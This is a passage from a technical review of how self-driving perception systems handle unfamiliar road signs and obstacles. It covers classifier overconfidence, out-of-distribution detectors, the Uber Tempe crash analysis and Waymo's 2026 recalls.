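| α | Lead of "80" | Confidence in "80" | Confidence with temperature T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.818 |
| 50 | 9 | 0.9999 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 19 | above 0.99999 | 0.9999 |

Temperature scaling, the usual fix for overconfidence on known signs, only halves the top class's lead over the others. An input must then lie further from the training data to reach a given confidence, but one far enough away will still pass any threshold below 1 that the designer picks. Hein and colleagues conclude that neither temperature scaling nor a reject option can detect these inputs.

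Real images can't move outward forever, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, and the researchers acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to them. To test such images, they multiplied images of random noise until four ordinary networks gave them 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. The networks still gave between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images a confidence above 95%. A car's camera is unlikely to record such images, but the test shows that the limits on pixel values don't remove the problem.

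The theorem shows that confident mistakes exist far from the training data, but it does not show how common they are among the things a camera sees. The conference magazine CVPR Daily therefore went further than the evidence when it concluded, in its report on the result, that a classifier's confidence "cannot be used for triggering human intervention". One of the networks in the paper was trained to read house numbers. Its average confidence was 0.98 on new house numbers and 0.73 on unrelated photographs of animals and vehicles. A threshold that kept 95% of the house numbers would have let through 35% of the unrelated photographs. Confidence therefore carries some information about unfamiliar images, but a car that relied on it alone would miss many of them.

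Radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues also analysed, behave differently. They score an image by its distance from stored training examples. When an image is far from all of those examples, the scores shrink towards zero and the confidence spreads evenly over the labels, so each of 43 sign classes would get about 2%. Hein and colleagues call it an important open problem to guarantee the same behaviour in commonly used neural networks.

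As a partial repair, they trained networks to spread their confidence evenly on noise images and on the most misleading variations of those images. Accuracy barely changed. The table shows the average confidence of a network that had learned ten classes of animals and vehicles:

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
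| Other classes of animals and objects | 0.764 | 0.764 |

The repair worked completely on noise and well on house numbers, but it did not help with images that resembled the training data. An unseen road sign is closest to this last case, because it has the same kind of outline, colours and background as the signs in the training set.

People can also deliberately alter images to induce high confidence. The four ordinary networks had an average confidence of at least 0.999 on test images altered this way. Those images were not road signs, but sign classifiers are often networks of the same kind. A confidence threshold therefore offers little protection against a sign altered to mislead the classifier.

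### Unfamiliar signs on Indian roads

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) tested a sign reader called Edge-TSR on four video recordings from Indian roads. They chose one recording for its unfamiliar signs, and the other three show dense city traffic, rain and unlit rural roads. Edge-TSR combines a detector, a tracker and a classifier trained on 41 classes, and it runs on a small computer that costs about $400. The researchers annotated 50,732 frames by hand, of which 24,721 contain signs.

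The first finding concerns familiar signs, and it comes from running three earlier systems on video after they had done well on still images. The detection score in the table rises when a system finds signs and falls when it produces false boxes.

| System | Detection score, still images | Detection score, video |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO-LLTS | 90.0% | 60.5% |
| YOLO-TS | 90.8% | 70.5% |
| LENS-Net | 94.5% | 65.7% |

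The still images came from the same recordings but excluded frames with severe glare or motion blur, while the video test kept every frame. The video test also used the recording with the densest traffic, which may explain part of the fall of 20 to 30 percentage points. Either way, a developer who calibrates confidence on selected still images is using easier images than the car will encounter.

On the recording of unfamiliar signs, Edge-TSR's detection score was 59.4%, compared with 73.1% in dense traffic. The share of signs it labelled correctly fell much further, from 75.3% to 37.1%. For deferral, this is better than a larger fall in detection, because when the car detects a sign but mislabels it, it at least has an image it could send to a human.

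The 37.1% figure covers two groups of signs. Some belonged to known classes but had unusual shapes, materials or lettering, and more varied training images could help with those. Others belonged to none of the 41 classes. Because the study reports one accuracy figure for both groups, it doesn't show how often the classifier gave a confident label to a sign from the second group.

The outcome varies in the published examples. The system correctly marked one unfamiliar direction board as "unknown" with 91% confidence. It labelled two others "direction" at 50% and 52%, low enough for a threshold to reject. But it also labelled a large decorative board "direction" at 89%. The board was blue and rectangular with white text, like the direction signs in the training data.

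A confidence threshold above 89% would have caught the decorative board, but it would also have sent many correct readings to a human. In the example frames from city traffic, correctly read signs had confidences of about 80% to 95%, and those in the rain had 85% to 93%. These are only a few frames, but in them the confidences for known and unknown signs overlap in the range where a designer would want to separate them.

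#### A label lock that ignores "unknown"

Mishra and colleagues describe another mechanism that makes this kind of mistake last. To stop labels from flickering between frames, Edge-TSR keeps the last five readings of each sign. It locks a label when at least three of the five agree and their average confidence is above 0.6, and then outputs that label regardless of any single new reading. It ignores readings of "unknown". Only another real label can replace the locked one, and it needs at least three readings and an average confidence more than 0.05 higher. If the decorative board were locked at 0.89, a rival label would need an average above 0.94.

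The lock helps with known signs. In dense traffic, the full stabilising mechanism raised accuracy from 64.8% to 75.3%. Without the lock, labels changed about three times as often. The paper also argues that suppressing "unknown" matters less for safety than suppressing a change from one real sign to another.

That reasoning suits a system that only has to output a stable label. In a car that defers to humans, an "unknown" reading should trigger a request for help, but the lock discards it. This is made worse because the label can lock on early readings, when the sign is still small in the image. In the road test, the car reached 71 km/h and at that speed travelled about 4 metres between readings, so a label could lock within 8 metres of the first reading. If sharper images from closer up then produced ten readings of "unknown", the system would still output "direction", and a deferral rule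 based only on the locked label would not trigger a request for help.

A designer could keep the lock for the displayed label and count "unknown" readings separately, so that several in a row trigger a request. This would still require a reliable way to produce those readings. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't do so for unseen classes and suggest adding a separate novelty test.

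### Testing whether an image is unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution detector gives each image an unfamiliarity score and flags images that score above a threshold. As with a confidence threshold, catching more unknown signs means flagging more known ones. The share of unknown signs a detector misses is therefore hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate.

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence, known in this research as the maximum softmax probability. The lower the confidence, the more unfamiliar the detector rates the image. This needs no extra computation, but it has all the weaknesses described above.

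An energy score uses the raw scores before softmax removes their overall level:

$$\text{energy} = -\log\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

The 80 sign with raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 has an energy of −4.17. Subtracting 10 from each score leaves the confidence at 0.844 but raises the energy to 5.83. An energy detector could therefore flag a sign for which every label has a low score. It would not help if an unseen sign produced one high score, as the 60 sign did in the network trained on 30 and 80.

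Feature-distance detectors look at the numbers inside the network that lead to the label. For each class, the developer calculates the average μ of these numbers over the training images, and a matrix Σ that describes how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new image with features x is

$$d = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

With a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) applies it to road users and gives the example of a deer that a classifier might confidently label as a car.

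A detector can use logical rules to check whether a label is consistent with the sign's appearance. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) uses three separate networks to predict a German sign's class, colour and shape. One rule is that a stop sign must be red and octagonal. Each rule has a weight learned from the training images, and breaking the stop-sign rule adds about 4.89 to the unfamiliarity score. An engineer can therefore trace an alarm to the rule that caused it, which no other method here allows. The rule score can also be combined with another detector's score.

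Kirchheim and Ortmeier compared these methods on the German benchmark. The middle column gives the probability that a detector ranks a random unknown image as more unfamiliar than a random known sign, so guessing would give 50%. The last column gives the share of known signs the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown images.

| Detector | Ranking score | Known signs wrongly flagged |
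|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 98.96% | 3.04% |
| Energy | 99.05% | 3.58% |
| Feature distance (Mahalanobis) | 99.23% | 1.85% |
| Ensemble of several classifiers | 99.80% | 0.86% |
| Colour and shape rules alone | 86.16% | 93.76% |
| Ensemble with rules | 99.89% | 0.54% |

For a car that passes 120 relevant signs an hour, softmax confidence would cause about 3.6 needless requests an hour, while the ensemble with rules would cause about one every 90 minutes. The rules alone are useless at this setting because some unrelated images satisfy them by chance. To catch 95% of the unknowns, a detector using only the rules has to flag images that break no rule, and these include most of the real signs.

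The rules also depend on the three networks making different mistakes. When the networks shared most of their layers, the ranking score for the rules alone fell to 53.6%, little better than guessing. The choice of network mattered more than the rules. An ensemble of ResNet-18 networks wrongly flagged 10.1% of known signs, and adding rules reduced this to 8.3%. An ensemble of vision transformers wrongly flagged 0.28% even without rules.

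None of the unknown images were road signs. Kirchheim and Ortmeier used photographs of rooms, landscapes, plants and animals, as well as random noise. Their results look strong enough for use in a car, but are much more informative about false boxes from the detector than about new signs. The rules would probably miss many new signs. If a classifier without a "50" label calls a 50 sign "80", the sign is still red and circular, so no rule is broken. The decorative board in India would also pass under a rule that direction signs are blue and rectangular.

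### New signs and things that are not signs

Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018), in *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, separately tested novelties, which are new classes of the same kind of object, and anomalies, which are anything unrelated. For a sign classifier, a local sign missing from the training set is a novelty, and a patch of wall that the detector boxed by mistake is an anomaly.

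In the first experiment, an ordinary network trained only on the handwritten digits 2, 6 and 7 accepted unfamiliar digits far more often than unrelated images. At a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the digits it had learned, it also accepted 34% of the 1s, 5s and 9s, but less than 1% of noise images and of photographed house numbers.

Their own method trains the network to place images in a space where distance measures similarity. During training, it takes two images at a time. If they show the same class, the loss pulls them together. If they show different classes, it pushes them apart until they are at least a set margin m from each other. For a distance D between the two images, the loss is

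$$\tfrac{1}{2}D^2 \;\text{ for the same class}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\, m-D)^2 \;\text{ for different classes}$$

Each known sign then forms a cluster, and an image far from every cluster counts as unfamiliar. There is no softmax, so the scores for the known labels don't have to add up to 1 when the image is unknown.

They tested this on Chinese road signs, training on half of the classes and using 30% as unseen signs. In the main test, they kept groups of similar signs together, such as all speed limits or all turning arrows, so that no unseen sign had a close look-alike in the training set. They also ran ten tests with random splits, in which the network might be trained on "turn left" and tested on "turn right" as an unseen sign. They compared the results with ODIN, a detector that applies temperature scaling and a small adjustment of the image before reading the softmax confidence.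 The table shows the share of unknown images that each method accepted when it accepted 95% of the known signs, so lower is better.

| Unknown images | ODIN | Learned distance |
|---|---|---|
| Background patches | 22.42% | 0.25% |
| Unseen signs, similar groups kept together | 8.74% | 5.23% |
| Unseen signs, random division | 20.85% | 21.05% |

The learned distance rejected nearly all the background patches. It gave a smaller advantage on distinctive new signs and none on signs with close relatives in the training set, about one in five of which got through. The random divisions are arguably too harsh, since a developer would rarely collect "turn left" and omit "turn right". But they are still relevant, because countries introduce new variants of old signs and a car that crosses a border will meet foreign versions of familiar ones.

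Training a classifier on examples of unknowns helps only if the examples are well chosen. When Masana and colleagues used other sign classes as the examples, the share of unseen signs accepted in the main test fell from 5.23% to 4.38%. When they used background patches instead, it rose to 8.65%. A developer who trains an "unknown" class on thousands of images of walls and billboards could therefore make the car worse at detecting new signs.

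Even with the better figures, many requests to the human would be needless, because unseen signs are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 signs were unseen and distinctive, the learned distance would flag 9 or 10 of them, along with about 50 of the 990 known signs, so only one request in six would concern an unseen sign. If only 1 in 1,000 were unseen, about one request in 54 would. At 120 signs an hour, there would be about six false alarms an hour.

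### Larger sign collections

One response is to train the classifier on more kinds of signs. Zhao and colleagues' dataset, TS-1M, has about 1.27 million images in 454 classes, including artificially varied copies. They used it to test how well classifiers transfer to new regions. For each of nine national collections, they trained classifiers without that collection or any other images from the same region, then tested them on that collection.

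In these tests and a tenth on a worldwide collection, the standard ResNet-50 network averaged 89.0% accuracy. CLIP, a model that had learned from images paired with text before its training on signs, averaged 93.5%. The gap was widest for Polish signs, where ResNet-50 reached 84.6% and CLIP reached 97.2%. On the rarest classes, those with fewer than 40 test images, CLIP reached 92.9%, about nine percentage points above ResNet-50.

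This is good evidence that broad training data makes foreign designs less of a problem. But the test signs belonged to the 454 classes, so the classifiers had generally seen each class in images from elsewhere. The test therefore measures whether a classifier can recognise a Polish version of a known sign, not how it handles a sign outside those classes.

### Reading a sign from its description

Vision-language models, which process images and text together, could in principle pick a sign's name from a list without being trained specifically on signs. The three models that Zhao and colleagues tested this way did poorly. CLIP chose the right one of 454 classes for 6.6% of images when given only the class names, and for 9.7% when also given a description of each sign's meaning and typical setting. BLIP reached at most 17.5% and LLaVA at most 17.2%. These are older open models, so their results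 are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

Descriptions can even make a classifier worse. A version of CLIP trained on signs with only their class names scored 95.5%, but adding the longer descriptions at test time lowered its score to 67.4%. Training with the descriptions from the start avoided this drop and raised the score slightly, to 95.8%. A developer therefore can't assume that a trained model will handle a new sign correctly after being given a description of it.

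Zhu, Sidhu and colleagues (2025), in *SignRAG*, got much better results by giving general-purpose models a library to consult. The library holds the 303 regulatory sign designs in Ohio's official manual. The system works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model describes the sign in words.
2. A second model converts the description into a list of 3,072 numbers.
3. A database returns the five library signs whose descriptions have the closest numbers.
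4. A language model compares the descriptions and chooses one of the five.

No part of SignRAG needs training on road signs, and an engineer can add a new sign by adding its design to the library. SignRAG chose the correct design for 95.58% of clean images of the 303 designs. Two general-purpose models scored below 10% on the same images without the library. Some of that gap may come from having to answer with official sign codes, since a model could identify a sign's meaning but not its code.

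Accuracy was 82.45% on 181 signs photographed from a car on Ohio roads. The correct sign was among the five candidates 96.45% of the time, so most errors came from the final choice among them. A human could be given that choice when the classifier is unsure, and could pick from five pictures faster than from a whole catalogue. However, the road signs covered only 20 of the 303 types, so the result provides little evidence about rare signs.

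To make a single entry match all speed limits, the system describes the number only as "a two-digit number", so it can identify a speed-limit sign but doesn't report the limit. Signs outside the library raise the same problem as unseen classes in an ordinary classifier, and the proposed solution is again a distance threshold. The system can reject an image if even the closest entry is far from the image's description. Zhu and colleagues plotted these distances for regulatory signs and for out-of-scope images, which included warning signs, guide signs and advertisements. They report a clear separation but no error rates, so this test can't be compared with the detectors above.

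SignRAG is also too slow for a moving car. Over 100 trials, it took 3.99 seconds on average and 32 seconds at worst, and the first description alone took about 2.5 seconds. Mishra and colleagues consider signs that stay visible for two to three seconds at 71 km/h. At that speed, a car travels about 79 metres in 3.99 seconds, so it would usually pass the sign before the answer arrived. The delay is partly due to the 2025 cloud services the researchers used, and faster models running inside the car could shorten it.

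Zhu and colleagues recommend the current version for processing images after a drive. A fleet operator could use it on signs that cars flagged as unfamiliar, then add the missing classes to the next version of the classifier. This would help cars that encounter those signs later, but the first car to encounter a new sign would still have to respond within seconds.

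## Objects and road conditions the system has no label for

A detector trained on other signs will often box a new one, because it still looks like a sign, stands beside the road and reflects laser light strongly. The classifier may then pick a wrong label. A mattress in the road, a flooded lane or a police officer waving cars through a red light may resemble nothing in the training data. Developers train a detector to box certain classes and treat the rest of the image as background, so it may not box these hazards. Without a box, there is no score that could trigger a question to a human.

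Missed detections limit how many unfamiliar objects any confidence threshold can refer to a human. If a detector draws boxes around a share d of these objects and the confidence test flags a share r of those boxes, the system refers d × r of the objects to a human. With d = 0.6 and r = 0.7, that is 42%. A perfect confidence test would raise it to 60%, and the car would still pass the other 40% without alerting a human.

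Detecting the object may not be enough either. A car avoids other road users by predicting where they will be in a few seconds, and the prediction often depends on the label, because a cyclist and a parked van behave differently. If the label keeps changing, the car may keep restarting its prediction. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

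### The Tempe crash

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 p.m., the car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) in the right-hand lane. The woman was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and its lidar detected her soon after.

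Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, the list of places where the software had already located the object, and from a goal that depended on the object's label. For example, it assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
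|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

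Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software always predicted that the woman would stay out of the car's lane. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers about 5.5 metres in 3.9 seconds, more than the width of a lane on that road, so a few seconds of unbroken tracking would have shown her moving sideways. At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards, but by 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked.

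The software labeled unknown objects "other". It gave them no goal, treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. A class for unknown objects therefore adds little safety if the planner treats them as harmless.

#### Why the car did not brake

When the car was 74 metres away, 3.9 seconds before the impact, it was travelling at 20 metres per second. Stopping within a distance s from a speed v takes a steady deceleration of

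$$a = \frac{v^2}{2s} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 74} \approx 2.7 \text{ m/s}^2$$

By the time the software recognised the danger, the car needed to brake much harder than in ordinary driving. Uber classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (rate of change of deceleration) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It didn't alert the operator when this second began. If the car still couldn't avoid the collision within those limits, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake as hard as the limits allowed just to make a collision less severe.

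Removing the one-second pause would have achieved little by itself. From 43 mph with about 22 metres left, a car that increases its deceleration by only 5 m/s² each second still hits at about 35 mph. The actual impact speed was 39 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and the same maximum of 7 m/s², the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. (These are rough estimates from the recorded speeds, and they ignore any lag in the brakes.)

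Uber told the investigators that it had added the pause because it was concerned that false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later removed the pause and saw no increase in false alarms. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this doesn't show what would have happened at 45 mph.

#### Recognition or design

The system gave the woman several wrong labels and never the right one, "pedestrian". This was partly a design failure, since the NTSB attributes the missing label to a design that did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's engineers also chose to discard the tracking history, treat unknown objects as stationary and limit emergency braking.

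Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its own system active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed, but it suggests that a much simpler backup could have prevented the death.

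Uber ran the recorded sensor data through new software that kept an object's tracking history when its label changed. Uber said this version labelled the woman correctly from 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The new version also had other changes, so the test doesn't show how much the tracking history alone would have helped.

The human backup also failed. The operator was supposed to watch the road and intervene in an emergency, but was streaming a television show on a phone, according to phone records. The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and for about five of the last six seconds before the impact. The only alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised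 Uber for rarely checking on its operators and for removing the second person from the car.

The software never prompted the driver for help while its labels were changing, although the changes were a sign of uncertainty. By 4.2 seconds before the impact, it had labelled the same person a vehicle, an unknown object and a vehicle again. A driver who had been looking elsewhere might not have understood a prompt in four seconds. But the car could have begun to slow gently at that point, even though the software had not identified what was ahead.

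### Scoring every pixel

A segmentation network can help find objects that a box-drawing detector ignores. It gives every pixel of an image a label such as "road", "car" or "sky", again using softmax. An object with no class still covers some pixels, and the network can give each of them an anomaly score. The simplest score is 1 minus the confidence in the pixel's top label. A patch of road with high scores may contain something unfamiliar.

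This score inherits the overconfidence of softmax on unfamiliar inputs. Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, therefore built a different score for a robot that rides mountain-bike trails. A large pretrained vision model turns each part of the image into a list of numbers f, called features. A small network then labels each pixel and also tries to reconstruct the features, producing a copy g. The confidence is the cosine similarity between the two:

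$$\text{confidence} = \frac{f \cdot g}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

The small network learns to reconstruct the kinds of terrain in its training images. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar things badly, so the two lists differ and the confidence falls. Jenelten and colleagues left the background class out of this part of the training, presumably so that the network would not also learn to reconstruct everything outside the trail.

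The robot combines the labels and confidence scores with lidar distances 30 times a second, giving low-confidence pixels less weight in its map. Jenelten and colleagues report that their score flags unseen obstacles at a usable threshold, while softmax confidence does not. However, the robot averaged 3.26 metres per second on its trail. A car on a freeway travels about nine times as fast, so it would need to detect a small object from much further away, when the object covers only a few pixels.

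### What the obstacle benchmarks measure

Researchers compare anomaly scores on a few public collections of road images. *Lost and Found*, from 2016, contains recordings of small objects, such as lost cargo, placed on real roads. *Fishyscapes* combines some of those images with street scenes that have foreign objects digitally pasted in. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* has one set of images with unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene and another with obstacles on the road ahead.

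A common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% recall, used earlier for unseen signs but counted here in pixels. It is the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags when it catches 95% of the pixels on unfamiliar objects. By 2023, the strongest methods flagged well under 1% of ordinary pixels on the obstacle images of *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, while plain softmax confidence flagged more than 10%.

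Even with a false-positive rate below 1%, most flagged pixels can be false alarms, because obstacles take up little of the image. An image of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels has about 2.1 million pixels. If an obstacle covers 2,100 of them, a method at this setting correctly flags about 2,000. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 21,000 ordinary pixels, so fewer than one flagged pixel in eleven belongs to the obstacle. Precision, the share of flagged pixels that belong to unfamiliar objects, measures this problem, and average precision summarises it over all thresholds.

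Both measures count pixels, so large objects dominate them. Suppose a test contains one object of 9,500 pixels and another of 500. A method that finds only the large one has already found 95% of the pixels. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* therefore also counts whole objects. It compares each flagged region with the true outline of the object and combines the hits, misses and false regions into a single score:

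$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false regions} + \text{misses}}$$

#### From false pixels to false stops

None of these measures shows how often a car would stop with no obstacle ahead, because that depends on how the pixels wrongly flagged as obstacles are arranged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, for example, if those pixels lie in thin lines along kerbs and shadows, software can discard them as too small to be obstacles, and the car never stops for them.

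Suppose the falsely flagged pixels form patches on the car's path, each covering 5% of the image. A rate of 0.1% means one frame in 50 contains a false patch. At ten frames per second, that is 720 of the 36,000 frames the car processes each hour. If each patch lasts one second, or ten frames, the car makes 72 needless stops an hour. To reduce this to one every ten hours, the developer would have to cut the rate by a factor of 720.

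Requiring the obstacle to appear in several frames in a row filters out brief errors, but not false alarms from a dark repair in the asphalt that looks odd in every frame. The check also takes time. Uber's one-second pause was a crude version of it, and at 43 mph the car travels 19 metres in a second.

### Finding obstacles without naming them

A car can also avoid an object without identifying it. Occupancy methods divide the space around the car into small cells and estimate whether each cell is full or empty. A laser pulse that returns from a cell is evidence that something is there, while a pulse that passes through is evidence that the cell is empty. For each cell, the software stores the logarithm of the odds that it is occupied, and it adds the evidence from each new reading:

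$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \ell_{\text{old}} + \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here q is the probability that the cell is occupied, given a single reading. Suppose a cell starts at even odds, so that ℓ = 0, and each returning pulse implies q = 0.7. Three such pulses raise ℓ to about 2.54, a probability of about 93%. The calculation doesn't use a list of classes. More recent systems use networks trained to estimate occupancy from camera images, and some also estimate how each occupied cell is moving.

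In Tempe, a method like this would have kept a record of occupied cells moving towards the car's lane, whatever label the classifier assigned. The car would still have needed a planner that braked for them.

Lidar can miss small objects at a distance. If its beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, they are 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so a 20-centimetre piece of debris can lie between two of them. The lidar is sure to hit the debris only within about 57 metres. A car at 65 mph that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 60 metres to stop, even with no reaction time. Cameras have finer resolution but don't measure distance directly. Jenelten and colleagues cite work on maps built from several cameras, in which adding measured distances brought the largest gains.

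Some occupied cells are also safe to drive through, such as those filled by a plastic bag or a cloud of steam. Standing water can be dangerous even though its surface may look flat and empty, and calm water can reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor. Even a good measurement of the surface doesn't reveal how deep the water is.

A closed lane may contain no obstacle. A line of cones means drivers must keep out, but an occupancy map shows a few narrow objects with gaps between them and a clear road beyond. A system that only looks for free space might choose the closed lane because it has no traffic.

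### Describing the scene in words

A vision-language model could in principle describe such a scene as "lane closed by cones" or "road under water, depth unclear". The planner can't act on a sentence, so another component has to convert it. Jenelten and colleagues describe a 2025 system by Miki for hiking robots that does this. Every ten seconds, the model turns a camera image into pairs of labels and risk values. A second network finds the matching areas in the image, and the software projects them onto a map of the terrain.

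Because the labels are free text, the system isn't limited to a fixed list. But it is too slow for a moving car, which travels about 290 metres in ten seconds at 65 mph. The sign-reading system that consults a library of designs was also too slow. Faster models will shorten the delay. For now, the descriptions are more useful for conditions that last for minutes, such as a flood or a construction zone, than for a person stepping into the road. A remote assistant could also use them to understand what kind of scene the car needs help with, though a fluent description can still be wrong.

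### Waymo's recalls in 2026

The Tempe crash involved an experimental car with a human on board. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs thousands of cars without drivers, and its 2026 recalls show which unusual conditions still cause problems in a large commercial fleet.

#### Standing water

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

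The car had detected the hazard, so better recognition of water might not have changed the outcome. Its response was the failure, because it slowed down for water of unknown depth when the cautious choice on a faster road was to stop. A car in this position could also ask a human whether to go on, since it has already detected the water. The form doesn't mention any request for remote assistance.

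As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This narrows the operational design domain without requiring the cars to handle water better, but it depends on predicting where floods will occur.

#### Freeway construction zones

The second recall covered different kinds of failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix in which its cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones.

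On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. If a car didn't recognise the zone, nothing would have prompted it to request human help. If it recognised the zone but ranked another hazard higher, its confidence could have been high and accurate, and a confidence threshold would not have helped.

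Cars with the same software also tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so one unusual road layout can produce five or seven incidents in a day. If a fleet operator detects the first incident quickly, it can reroute the other cars to avoid repeats.

Waymo restricted freeway driving and then updated the software on all 3,871 affected vehicles by 29 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them a higher priority. Cars now slow down when they detect a possible construction zone, instead of waiting for a definite detection. Waymo also enabled more remote assistance for cars that enter a freeway construction zone, but that help comes after the car has wrongly entered the zone, when workers may already be ahead.

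#### Traffic directed by hand

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had already completed a software update on 6 November.

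The car evidently recognised the officer at first. If it then dropped the instruction when the officer disappeared from view, the fault would resemble the lost tracking history in Tempe, but Waymo's public account doesn't establish whether that happened. A car should keep obeying an instruction to stop until someone withdraws it, even if it can no longer see the person who gave it.

#### Closed lanes and the California ban

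The other November recall, of 4,488 vehicles, concerned closed freeway lanes and came less than five months after the construction-zone update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three followed another attempted fix, a 6 November software update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall document quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The document describes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so the fault again involves both recognition and response.

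California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A spokesperson told KQED that the company's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The department said this had continued after the restrictions and corrections that followed incidents in May, and cited three cars that entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

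It also cited a car that appeared to try to pass a Highway Patrol traffic break. In a traffic break, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California but slowed down and stayed behind the police car on first encountering one. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, according to Rivers. A detector could recognise every police car and still miss the traffic break, because drivers are expected to infer it from how the cars move.

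Waymo attributes the closed-lane incidents to unusual circumstances and reports no collisions or injuries from them. It also says its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers, and Rivers cites a company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. That figure could be correct and still not address the regulator's concern, because closed lanes are a very small part of all driving, and a car that enters one without hitting anybody puts workers at risk without adding to the crash count. Calculating a rate from the eleven incidents would also require the number of closed lanes the cars passed correctly.

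Waymo stopped its freeway trips across the United States soon after the California order, and in late November it was still working on a permanent fix. The California restriction remains until the company shows the department that it has corrected the problem.

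## Monitors that check the classifier while the car drives

A runtime monitor checks another component's output while the car drives and can withhold that output. A monitor for a sign classifier judges each label using evidence that the confidence score leaves out, such as the weather, the car's location, earlier frames or other classifiers' labels. Most monitors need a cropped image from the detector, so they can't help with a sign that the detector missed.

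| Monitor | What it produces | Misread known sign | Unseen sign | Missed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty wrapper | Upper bound on the chance that a label is wrong | Yes | Only with an added novelty test | No |
| SafeML II | Distance between recent images and training images | If the images have changed | If the change lasts | No |
| Conformal prediction | Set of plausible labels | Yes | Sometimes | No |
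| Weighted voting | One label from several classifiers | Yes | Only if the classifiers disagree | No |
| Missed-sign monitor | Alarm for a place where the detector drew no box | No | Only if the detector missed it | Yes |

### The uncertainty wrapper

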